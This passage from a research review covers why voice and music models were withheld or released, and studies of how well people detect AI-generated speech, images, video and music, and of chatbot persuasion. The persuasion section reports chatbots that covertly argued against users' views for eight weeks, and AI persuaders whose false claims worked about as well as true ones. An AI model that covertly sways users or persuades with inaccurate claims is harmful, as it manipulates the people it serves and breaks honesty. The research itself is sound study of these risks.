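In *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta says it is withholding the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". The Independent noted at the time that Meta did not point to specific harms. The research paper, *Voicebox* (2023), is slightly more precise, attributing the risk to the model's ability to generate speech in the style of arbitrary people.

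Meta's main evidence concerned a remedy, a detector that its researchers trained to tell real speech from Voicebox's. Meta's announcement calls the detector "highly effective", but the paper gives a more qualified account. The detector easily distinguished original recordings from Voicebox's output, but it did much worse when the real recordings had also gone through software that took the sound apart and rebuilt it. The second test is more informative because rebuilding the sound can leave traces, and the detector may have been responding to those in the first test.

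In the harder test, the detector was reliable when Voicebox had generated 90% of a clip. If someone altered one sentence of a genuine speech, there would be much less generated audio to detect. Even a perfect detector would be little use to a person who answers the phone and hears a fake of a relative's voice asking for money.

Meta withheld the model "at this time" but did not say what would allow a wider release. It published the method so that other researchers could build on it, which leaves its decision open to the same objection as the decision to withhold GPT-2, that others could copy the model.

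Microsoft gave a fuller explanation for VALL-E 2 a year later. Its *VALL-E Family* describes the model as the first of its kind to reach "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than the original recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker on two standard datasets. The accompanying paper, *VALL-E 2* (2024), warns in its ethics statement that people could use the model to fool voice identification systems or impersonate a specific speaker.

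Microsoft called VALL-E 2 purely a research project and said it had no plans to put the model in a product or give the public access. It said that any use of the model with real speakers should include a procedure to ensure that each speaker approves and a program to detect synthetic speech. The consent requirement closely resembles the one OpenAI had set out three months earlier. Neither company said how reliable a consent check would need to be.

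### VibeVoice and the limits of taking a model back

Fourteen months after VALL-E 2, Microsoft put a different voice model, VibeVoice, online for anyone to download. It turns a script and short voice samples into a conversation, such as a podcast, of up to 90 minutes and four speakers. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VibeVoice Technical Report*, tested its output on 24 people, who rated the larger version above systems from Google and ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices.

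The report lists impersonation, fraud and disinformation as risks but does not measure them. It recommends that users avoid misleading people and use the model only for research. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*, every audio file also carried an audible notice and an inaudible watermark.

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August and removed its speech-generating code on 5 September, after the company "discovered instances" of people using the tool in ways it had not intended, according to the project's public page (*VibeVoice*, 2025). Microsoft didn't describe what those people had done, how many there were, or whether anyone was harmed.

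In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in someone else's copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". The current notice omits that condition, which no developer can meet for a model people have already downloaded.

The withdrawal was also only partial. The smaller version's weights remain available on Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page, which the project page still links to. A user re-uploaded the larger version to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Removing the code made VibeVoice less convenient to use, but people who wanted to clone a voice could still get the model.

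In December 2025, Microsoft published the weights of a smaller, faster VibeVoice model. *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* explains that the company left out the component that converts a recording into a form the model can use, so people can use only the voices Microsoft supplies. The terms forbid cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, even for satire. They also forbid using the model for live deepfakes on phone or video calls. The model's page shows more than 268,000 downloads in a month.

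That page also compares the new model with the two that Microsoft and Meta had withheld. On a standard test of how closely generated speech resembles the original speaker, VibeVoice Realtime scored 0.695, Voicebox 0.662 and VALL-E 2 0.643. One benchmark doesn't settle which model is best at cloning, but if similarity alone decided access, Microsoft should have been at least as reluctant to publish this model as it was to publish VALL-E 2. The company seems to have concluded, as OpenAI did with its preset voices, that it could offer realistic speech widely as long as it controlled whose voice the model used.

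Other developers have named the same danger and still published a voice-cloning model. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists fraud, disinformation and copying a person's voice without consent among the possible misuses of its model, which anyone can download for research. It urges people who build products with the model to consider watermarks and consent checks. OpenAI, by contrast, treated a consent check as a condition of broad release.

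### Music from Jukebox to Lyria 3

OpenAI was much less cautious about releasing its music model, Jukebox, in 2020 than it had been about GPT-2. Jukebox generated songs, including basic singing, in the style of an artist the user chose, and could imitate singers' voices. OpenAI announced in *Jukebox* that it was releasing the weights and code for non-commercial use only, and that it had trained the model on 1.2 million songs it had collected from the web. It mentioned that it was researching intellectual property issues, but did not treat them as a reason to delay the release.

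Jukebox was too limited to worry many people. It took about nine hours to produce one minute of music, so it could hardly have flooded a streaming service, and the first ten musicians OpenAI showed it to did not find it immediately useful in their work. But OpenAI presented the slowness as a technical shortcoming and suggested ways to fix it.

Google was more cautious in January 2023, when it described MusicLM, a model that turns written descriptions into music. Music Business Worldwide's *Google trained ‘experimental AI’ to generate high-fidelity songs from text prompts* reports that Google had trained it on 280,000 hours of audio. The researchers were concerned about bias, cultural appropriation and the "potential misappropriation of creative content". On the last concern, they studied memorisation, in which a model reproduces recognisable parts of its training data. They found few exact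 copies, but called for more work on the risks and wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point".

Four months later, Google let the public try MusicLM. Users typed a description, received two versions of a song and voted for the one they preferred. They couldn't download the model, so this wasn't quite a reversal. But Google had set no standard in its January statement for deciding when the risks were under control.

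Competition may explain the timing better than legal worries alone, as the test opened on the day Google announced a wide range of other AI products. Weeks earlier, YouTube had removed a viral song with AI-generated imitations of Drake and The Weeknd after a copyright claim from Universal Music Group. If anything, that gave Google more reason to hesitate.

In June 2023, Meta took another approach with MusicGen, publishing the weights for non-commercial use and addressing the copyright problem through the training data. In *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), Copet, Kreuk and colleagues reported training it on 20,000 hours of licensed music. They also acknowledged that such models could compete unfairly with artists, which licensing the training data doesn't prevent, and called this an open problem.

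Meta announced MusicGen and Voicebox in the same month, but released the music model and withheld the voice model. The difference in output type could explain this, but the models also differed in their ability to imitate people. Voicebox could copy a speaker from a two-second clip, while MusicGen could not convincingly imitate a singer because Meta had removed vocals from its training data. Meta may have been responding to Voicebox's ability to copy voices more than to a general belief that speech is riskier than music.

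By February 2026, Google was offering music generation to every adult user of its Gemini app. Google's *A new way to express yourself* introduces Lyria 3, which makes 30-second tracks with lyrics and vocals. If a user names an artist, the app treats the name as "broad creative inspiration" and aims for a similar style or mood. Filters check the results against existing content, and each track carries Google's inaudible SynthID watermark. Google concedes that its approach "might not be foolproof" and invites people to report tracks that may violate their rights.

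Google says less about what it trained Lyria 3 on. In its announcement, it says only that it was "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements", which does not mean it licensed every recording. Google DeepMind (2026) says in the model card that it trained the model on "audio data" with written captions.

Google was a little more specific about Lyria 3 Pro, a later version. The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* quotes Google's claim that it used material that YouTube and Google have a right to use under their "terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law". People accept the terms of service when they upload to YouTube, and partner agreements are deals with businesses such as record labels. "Applicable law" could be much broader and include recordings that Google has no agreement to use but believes it can use legally. Without a list of sources, nobody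 outside the company can tell how much of the music falls into each group.

One reason to want that list is a 2024 Billboard report, cited in Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3*, that Google had trained earlier music models on copyrighted recordings before it approached the owners about licences. The report doesn't show whether Google did the same for Lyria 3, but it means a general assurance is weak evidence.

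### Sound effects

Developers have said little about the dangers of synthetic sound effects, such as rain or barking dogs. Audiobox, Meta's successor to Voicebox, generates both speech and sound effects and is the clearest example of a restricted release. Meta announced in *Audiobox* (2023) that only selected researchers and institutions would get the model, under a research-only licence, although the public could try a demonstration on Meta's website.

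Meta watermarked everything Audiobox produced, including sound effects, but its stated concern was "voice impersonation or other abuses". Anyone who wanted to add a voice to the demonstration had to read out a prompt that changed every few moments, which made it hard to use an old recording of somebody else. OpenAI's fixed consent sentence lacks that protection. Meta's announcement doesn't discuss harms from fake sound effects, such as a recording of gunfire that could conceivably cause a panic. Meta seems to have restricted the sound effects because they came from the same model as the voices.

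### How the reasons compare

| Decision | Harm named | Evidence cited | Restriction chosen | Condition for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, 2024) | Impersonation, especially in an election year | The model's abilities; experience of partners | A few partners, with speakers' consent | Speaker check and no-go voice list |
| GPT-4o speech (OpenAI, 2024) | Fraud, false information | Outside testers; tests of the classifier | Preset voices only | None stated |
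| GPT-4o music (OpenAI, 2024) | Reproducing copyrighted content | No figures | Music filters; no singing in the first trial | None stated |
| Voicebox (Meta, 2023) | Unspecified misuse; copying arbitrary speakers | Tests of a detector | Model and code withheld | None stated |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, 2024) | Impersonation, fooling voice identification | The model's abilities | No public access | Speaker approval and a detector |
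| VibeVoice (Microsoft, 2025) | Impersonation, fraud, disinformation | Unspecified misuse after release | Code removed, smaller model's weights left online | At first, that misuse be impossible; later dropped |
| Audiobox, speech and effects (Meta, 2023) | Voice impersonation | Tests of its watermark | Selected researchers; public demonstration | None stated |
| Jukebox (OpenAI, 2020) | None; intellectual property a research topic | Feedback from ten musicians | Non-commercial use | Already downloadable |
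| MusicLM (Google, 2023) | Bias, cultural appropriation, misappropriated work | Study of memorisation | No release, then a public test | "More future work" on the risks |
| MusicGen (Meta, 2023) | Unfair competition for artists | No measurements of harm | Non-commercial use | Already downloadable |
| Lyria 3 (Google, 2026) | Copying artists or existing recordings | No figures | Output filters and a watermark | Already open to adult users |

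A company can guard against impersonation by asking the speaker for permission before cloning their voice. Asking the user for permission doesn't prevent misappropriation in music, because a model may draw on millions of recordings and the user usually has no right to give permission for any of them. Music developers therefore rely on licences for the training data and filters on the output.

Withholding a music model doesn't prevent the part of the harm musicians complain about that occurs when the model is trained. Google's refusal to release MusicLM in January 2023 stopped the public from using it to generate copies, but the company had already trained it on 280,000 hours of audio. Most of the harm from a voice model occurs when someone uses it on a victim, so restricting who can use it addresses the danger more directly.

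The two kinds of harm overlap in singing. The imitation of Drake and The Weeknd was a piece of music, but it became notorious because it copied their voices. Dream Track, a YouTube tool that now uses Lyria 3, originally offered AI versions of the voices of Charlie Puth, T-Pain and other artists who had agreed to take part. If a policy had separate rules for "voice" and "music" models, it would be hard to decide which should apply to either case.

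Almost none of the evidence in the table measures harm to people. Google counted memorised music, Meta tested a detector, and OpenAI tested a classifier. Those results help show whether a model can copy something or whether a safeguard works, but not how many people would lose money or work. Only Microsoft said that actual misuse had changed its decision, in the case of VibeVoice, and it did not disclose the details.

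Developers have a partial defence, because they cannot count victims of a model that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI could not have produced statistics on fraud with Voice Engine in March 2024. But people were already using other cloning tools, and OpenAI had set a better example with GPT-2, when outside researchers tested how readers responded to its fake news. OpenAI and Meta could have arranged a similar study of whether listeners mistake a cloned voice for someone they know. Instead, the Voicebox and VALL-E 2 papers measure how closely the output resembles a speaker and report a higher score as progress, although fraudsters would want the same ability.

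## Experiments on whether people can recognise AI-generated media

University researchers have run many of the tests on listeners and viewers that developers left out. Most of these studies cover a single output type and use their own volunteers and fakes, so their scores are hard to compare. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, a 2023 survey by Frank, Herbert and colleagues, is an exception because it covered speech, pictures and text.

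### Speech, pictures and text in one survey

Frank and colleagues preregistered their design and analysis plan, then surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. They randomly assigned each person to one output type. Participants rated 30 samples (32 for pictures) on a scale from −3, "definitely non-human", to +3, "definitely human". AI generated half of the samples, but the researchers didn't tell participants the proportion.

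The fake speech came from Tacotron 2, a program that reads text aloud. The fake pictures were StyleGAN2 faces that an earlier study had checked for obvious flaws. For the fake text, GPT-3 received the headline and summary of a real news story and wrote the rest. The researchers dropped people who finished unusually quickly or slowly, or who gave every sample the same rating. The remaining 2,609 participants classified the following shares of samples correctly.

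| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Pictures | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| Text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%, so most people could hardly tell the difference. The researchers had predicted that text would be the least convincing, but speech was. They suspected that the German recordings were of poor quality, and pointed out that GPT-3 was far larger than their speech model. If they are right, the differences between the rows are due more to the three models than to whether the output was speech, pictures or text. All three models are now obsolete, so the scores are best read as results for 2022.

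### Accuracy, chance and bias

American participants in that survey called 70–78% of samples human, whether or not a human had made them. This habit can make people look better at the task than they are, as Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) show in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They played 50 British listeners 40 recordings of people and 40 voice clones made with ElevenLabs. Listeners called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human.

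Suppose someone with those rates hears 100 recordings, half of them clones. They accept 31 of the 50 real voices as human, but also 29 of the 50 clones. They therefore judge 52 recordings correctly (31 real voices and 21 clones), two more than if they had answered "human" every time.

Researchers separate the ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from the tendency to prefer one answer (bias). If H is the share of real voices called human and F the share of clones called human, then:

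- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. Here z(62%) is 0.305 and z(58%) is 0.202, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.10 and a bias of about −0.25. Zero sensitivity means that a listener can't tell the voices apart, and a negative bias means a tendency to answer "human". Lavan and colleagues calculated both scores for each listener and averaged them, getting a sensitivity of 0.10, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and a bias of −0.29.

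### Cloned voices

Lavan and colleagues also tested voices that ElevenLabs had invented from settings for gender, age and accent. Listeners judged only 41% of these to be human, compared with 81% of the real recordings. OpenAI lets any customer create a voice from a description but vets those who want to copy one. In this experiment, copied voices were harder to recognise as fake than invented ones. However, the tools date from October 2024, and invented voices may have become as convincing as copied ones since then.

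The victim of a scam call is more likely to wonder whether the voice is their daughter's than whether it is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both questions with clones of 220 speakers. In one study, 304 listeners who didn't know that AI was involved heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They seldom confused two real people with similar voices, so they weren't answering "same" to everything.

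Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that detecting synthetic speech and judging a speaker's identity are different tasks, and that someone can be fairly good at the first in general and still accept a particular clone as a particular person. All the speakers were strangers to the listeners, and the clips lasted about five seconds on average. A parent knows a child's voice far better, but may be panicking and hearing it over a bad line.

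People's accuracy at detecting cloned voices varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) finds that a large proportion of earlier studies report accuracy between 60% and 80%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was below chance. Participants listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech models can now imitate, and often judged human recordings to be artificial.

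### Pictures and video

Studies of pictures disagree even more. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to judge whether portraits were AI-generated, and average accuracy was 85%. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both in use in July 2025. But two thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-generated. If the 20 that each person saw had the same mix, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, so 85% is less impressive than it looks. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about six percentage points for every ten years of age.

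In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), by contrast, 165 people averaged only 54% accuracy. Pavão had picked difficult Midjourney pictures, which may explain part of the gap, although Kim and Kim had also used a method meant to make their portraits realistic. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76% of AI pictures overall, but the rate ranged from 32% to 99% depending on the picture. Someone who wants to deceive people can generate a hundred pictures and use the most convincing one, so the 32% is more relevant to misuse than the 76%.

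How well people recognise AI-generated pictures also depends on the subject. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58% of AI pictures of everyday life but only 40% of those showing higher-stakes scenes.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 Americans silent video clips of everyday scenes, half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was AI-generated 62.5% of the time and, unlike Lavan's listeners, showed almost no preference for answering "human". On average, they predicted their own score almost exactly, but those who were overconfident in individual answers were also more willing to share the clips.

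In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers had a similar overall score of 60%. They recognised 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still picture but only 43% of those generated from a written description. A different model made each kind, so the gap could be a difference between products, and there were only six clips of each. Sarfraz and colleagues also report a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but their figures don't support this, since viewers judged 64% of the real clips and about 43% of the AI ones to be real, slightly more than half of all clips. Viewers were suspicious mainly of real nature footage, which they judged correctly only 48% of the time.

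### Music and text

The research firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer (2025). Participants heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and Deezer announced that 97% could not tell the difference. O'Brien, an editor at The Verge, explained that the 97% included everyone who got even one track wrong.

Someone who flipped a coin for each of the three tracks would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5%. Only 3% of Deezer's listeners did, so random guessing alone can't explain the result. A strong preference for answering "human" would be enough to explain it. Someone who ignored the music and called 80% of tracks human would correctly label the two AI tracks and one human track 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% of the time. An unlucky choice of tracks could also explain it, and three tracks are too few to rule that out. Deezer, which has applied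 for patents on software that detects AI music, didn't report how many people got two out of three.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, tested whether listeners could tell AI-generated songs from human ones. They paired songs that users of Suno, a commercial music generator, had posted on Reddit with songs that independent artists recorded before Suno existed. When the pairs were random, listeners who chose one song as AI-generated were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66% of the time, perhaps because differences in style no longer distracted them. These scores exclude the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't tell". People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, and many listeners said they relied on the vocals.

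People already had trouble recognising AI-generated text when models were much weaker. In 2019, readers rated GPT-2's better news stories nearly as credible as real ones. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which, under one condition, people couldn't reliably tell machine-written poems from human ones. Someone reading a short passage has little to inspect beyond its style and claims.

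### The same speech as transcript, sound and video

To isolate the effect of format, researchers need to keep the message the same. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, using 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. For each speech, some of the 501 participants read a transcript, others heard the audio, and others watched a video. They judged whether the politician had really given the speech, not whether AI had written it.

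Participants were right about 57% of transcripts, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound, so the more realistic formats were less deceptive. Viewers can notice mistakes in a fabricated video's face, voice or timing, whereas a fabricated transcript only has to contain something the politician might have said.

That experiment used voice actors for the fake speech. In a later one, Groh and colleagues used synthetic speech and better video, and accuracy fell to 65% for audio and 74% for video, while it stayed at 58% for transcripts. Video's lead over text shrank from 29 percentage points to 16. Some of the drop may instead be because participants no longer learned after each answer whether they had been right.

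Pictures can also make a fake voice more convincing. When Groh and colleagues put an actor's imitation over genuine footage, people recognised the imitation about 75% of the time, compared with about 85% from the sound alone. A picture with no mistakes seems to make people trust the voice more, so developers can't assume that video will remain the easiest format to check.

### When a mistake is costly

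People's inability to recognise a model's output doesn't by itself make the model dangerous to release. Someone who enjoys a song without realising that AI made it has lost very little. Some would have preferred to know, and 40% of the streaming users in Deezer's survey said they would skip such a track. Musicians may lose income too, but they would also lose it if every listener knew and didn't care.

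A reader who learns something true from an essay is no worse off because a model wrote it, although the authorship may matter to a teacher who has to mark it. A false essay misleads people whoever wrote it. A cloned voice, however, does harm because the listener is mistaken about where the sound came from. A father who believes that his daughter is on the phone may send his savings to a stranger, when he would have sent nothing if he had known the voice was cloned.

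A faked sexual image of a classmate can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake. Detection scores are therefore most useful for judging harms that depend on someone being fooled. Even then, the average can mislead. If a fraudster calls 1,000 families and 99% of them recognise the cloned voice, ten are still at risk. A high detection rate offers little protection when attempts cost little and each success pays well.

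Outside the laboratory, people have clues that most experiments remove, such as an unfamiliar phone number or an out-of-character request for money. They can also ask others. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum where members investigate suspicious media together. Asking others helps much more with a viral picture than with a phone call.

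Experiments usually tell people to look for fakes, but a frightened parent targeted with one gets no such warning. Groh and colleagues instead asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech. Participants voiced suspicion about 32% of fabricated videos, 13% of fabricated audio clips and 7% of fabricated transcripts.

### Warnings and the cost of doubt

In the same experiment, some participants saw an obvious deepfake before the speeches, as a warning. This raised suspicion of fabricated speeches by 7.4 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and of genuine speeches by 6.3 points. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious without making them much better at telling fabricated speeches from genuine ones.

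Training has had mixed results. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, found that hearing examples of fake speech first helped listeners only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices, but the listeners still couldn't tell those voices from human ones. Training may work better for pictures. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, seeing a few examples raised people's recognition of AI pictures from 42% to 56% without making them worse at recognising real ones.

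Doubting every voice would not solve the problem. Suppose that one phone call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice and that a listener performs as well as Barrington and colleagues' volunteers. Over 1,000 calls, the listener would have a 61% chance of identifying the clone but would also mistake about 326 genuine callers for clones. This problem is less visible in experiments where half the samples are fake. When fakes are rare, it is sensible for people to tend to assume that a voice is human, and developers can't expect them to stop.

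Good fakes also make people doubt real recordings. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human voices in two experiments. Listeners judged 81% of them to be human when the fakes were invented voices, but only 62% when the fakes were clones. Such doubt could lead people to disbelieve a genuine emergency call, or help a politician caught on tape dismiss the recording as fake. For phone calls, calling back on a known number avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the caller sounds.

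### Does the gap between output types last?

These studies don't give a stable ranking of output types by how easily people recognise them. Speech was the easiest to recognise in 2022, but by late 2024 Lavan's listeners could barely distinguish cloned voices from real ones. Frank's participants did no better than chance on StyleGAN2 faces, whereas Kim and Kim's did well on faces from much newer models. Output from newer models therefore isn't always harder to recognise, perhaps because people learn what a popular generator's pictures look like.

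Recognition rates also differ more within a type of media than between most types. They ranged from 32% to 99% for individual AI pictures and from 43% to 79% for different kinds of AI video, while the averages for video and cloned voices were often within a few percentage points of each other. Groh's experiments are the best evidence that fakes are easier to recognise in sound and video than in text, but this difference comes from flaws that developers are trying to remove. The harm a mistake can do is less likely to change with the next model. For example, even an imperfect imitation of a relative could be used to empty someone's bank account, whereas a perfect imitation of a stranger's singing would do the listener almost no harm.

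## Experiments on persuasion, fraud and emotional attachment

A model can influence people who know it is not a person. Someone who argues with a chatbot about the minimum wage may change their opinion, and someone who talks to one every evening may grow attached to it. To study these risks, researchers have to measure what people think, do or feel afterwards.

### OpenAI's persuasion tests of GPT-4o

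In 2024, OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o was in text and in speech, using thresholds it had registered in advance. It rated speech low risk, but text "marginally" reached medium. OpenAI gave each model the rating of its worst category, so the text result raised GPT-4o's overall rating from low to medium. OpenAI could still release the model because its policy held back only models that passed the high threshold.

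In the text study, participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about selected political topics. OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive than the human articles overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases.

The voice study surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Participants listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, with either a human or GPT-4o as the speaker, and OpenAI measured how their hypothetical party preference changed. AI clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. OpenAI then played participants clips supporting the other side, to limit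 any lasting influence.

The 78% and 65% are easy to misread because they are relative to different human baselines. For example, if a human clip moved listeners by 2 points and a human conversation by 4, the AI clip would move them by about 1.6 points and the AI conversation by 2.6. The AI conversation would then be more persuasive than the AI clip despite its lower percentage.

Comparing the voice rating with the text rating is harder still. One study measured opinions on particular issues and the other measured support for a party, which people may hold more firmly. The text study compared GPT-4o with professional articles, while the voice study compared it with human audio clips and live human conversation. The low rating for voice therefore doesn't show that the same words persuade less when GPT-4o speaks them. Some of OpenAI's testers had feared that speech would make the model unusually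 persuasive, and the rating doesn't support that either.

### The same message in different formats

A cleaner test gives people the same words in different formats. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues did this with real videos in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021). Across two experiments, 7,609 Americans watched a video, read its transcript or received no information. The first experiment used 48 political advertisements and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19.

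According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, people were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened if they saw it on video than if they read about it. Video's advantage over text was only a third as large for changes in attitudes and behaviour. A viewer can believe that a politician made a speech and still disagree with it.

The difference between video and transcript was about as large as the difference between transcript and nothing. The researchers took this as a sign that video's advantage is limited. But it also means that video moved people about twice as far as text did. Both effects were small, but doubling a small effect could still matter to someone with an audience of millions.

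Wittenberg and her co-authors didn't test audio on its own. Groh and colleagues did, but they measured whether people thought the speeches were genuine, not whether the speeches changed anyone's mind.

Most experiments with talking AI haven't tested whether speech persuades better than text. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all used the same prompt, but the researchers randomly assigned each one a male- or female-sounding voice. The voice made no difference overall, but participants penalised female-sounding agents for taking positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. How a voice sounds can therefore affect how people receive an argument. Everyone was on the phone, so the experiment can't show how speech compares with text.

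*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested typed conversations with 32 people and spoken ones with 24. Both changed opinions more than control conversations on other topics did. The groups are far too small to show which format is more persuasive, and the reported totals seem to leave only nine people in the control group. Participants in the spoken conversations could also read a transcript as they talked.

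Other comparisons change several things at once. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate to a typed conversation with a chatbot. This is a sensible way to test whether a campaign would do better with a chatbot than with an advertisement, but it can't isolate the effect of video, because the speaker, the length and the chance to reply also differ.

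### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Whether people can answer back seems to matter a good deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In most conditions, participants chatted by text with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model.

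Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than its written message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). Output type can't explain this, because the conversations and the messages were both text. Some of the gain may come from the extra time and argument, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words.

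The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Small models can be made as persuasive as some larger ones. The researchers built a program that predicted which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many small open-weight models can run on a laptop, so a developer that restricts only its largest text model won't stop people from getting persuasive chatbots.

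Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid people who argue for a living or for sport to compete with leading AI models in typed conversations about British policy. The participants they tried to persuade weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
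|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models (first two studies) | 13.9 |

The coaching, which lasted about eight hours, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place.

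The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the restriction, the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing the false ones.

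Text may therefore have an advantage over speech that is unrelated to realism. A 294-word reply takes roughly two minutes to say aloud, and few people on the phone would listen to all of it. A model that talks at a normal pace also loses much of the speed that distinguished it from the debaters. This could help explain why GPT-4o's voice did worse than human speakers in OpenAI's tests, although those tests differed in too many other ways for anyone to be sure.

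There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in spoken or face-to-face conversation, which could help or hinder human persuaders. They also cite recent research that, like Wittenberg's, found political messages only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

### Why the effect shrinks in ordinary use

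All of these experiments paid people to engage with an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, participants in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

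Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert arguments changed support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The main problem was that participants seldom saw the covert arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of participants had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news stories and topic suggestions to the site to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject.

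Low exposure explains only part of the gap. After adjusting for people who never received an argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that mentioned basic income, against 212 in the open chat. Timing may also have mattered, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old. Among people whose chatbot had an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099, although that group wasn't randomly selected.

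Survey experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once someone is in a sustained political conversation with it, and the field experiment shows that such conversations are rare. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users noticed even the restrained version in the field experiment. They rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

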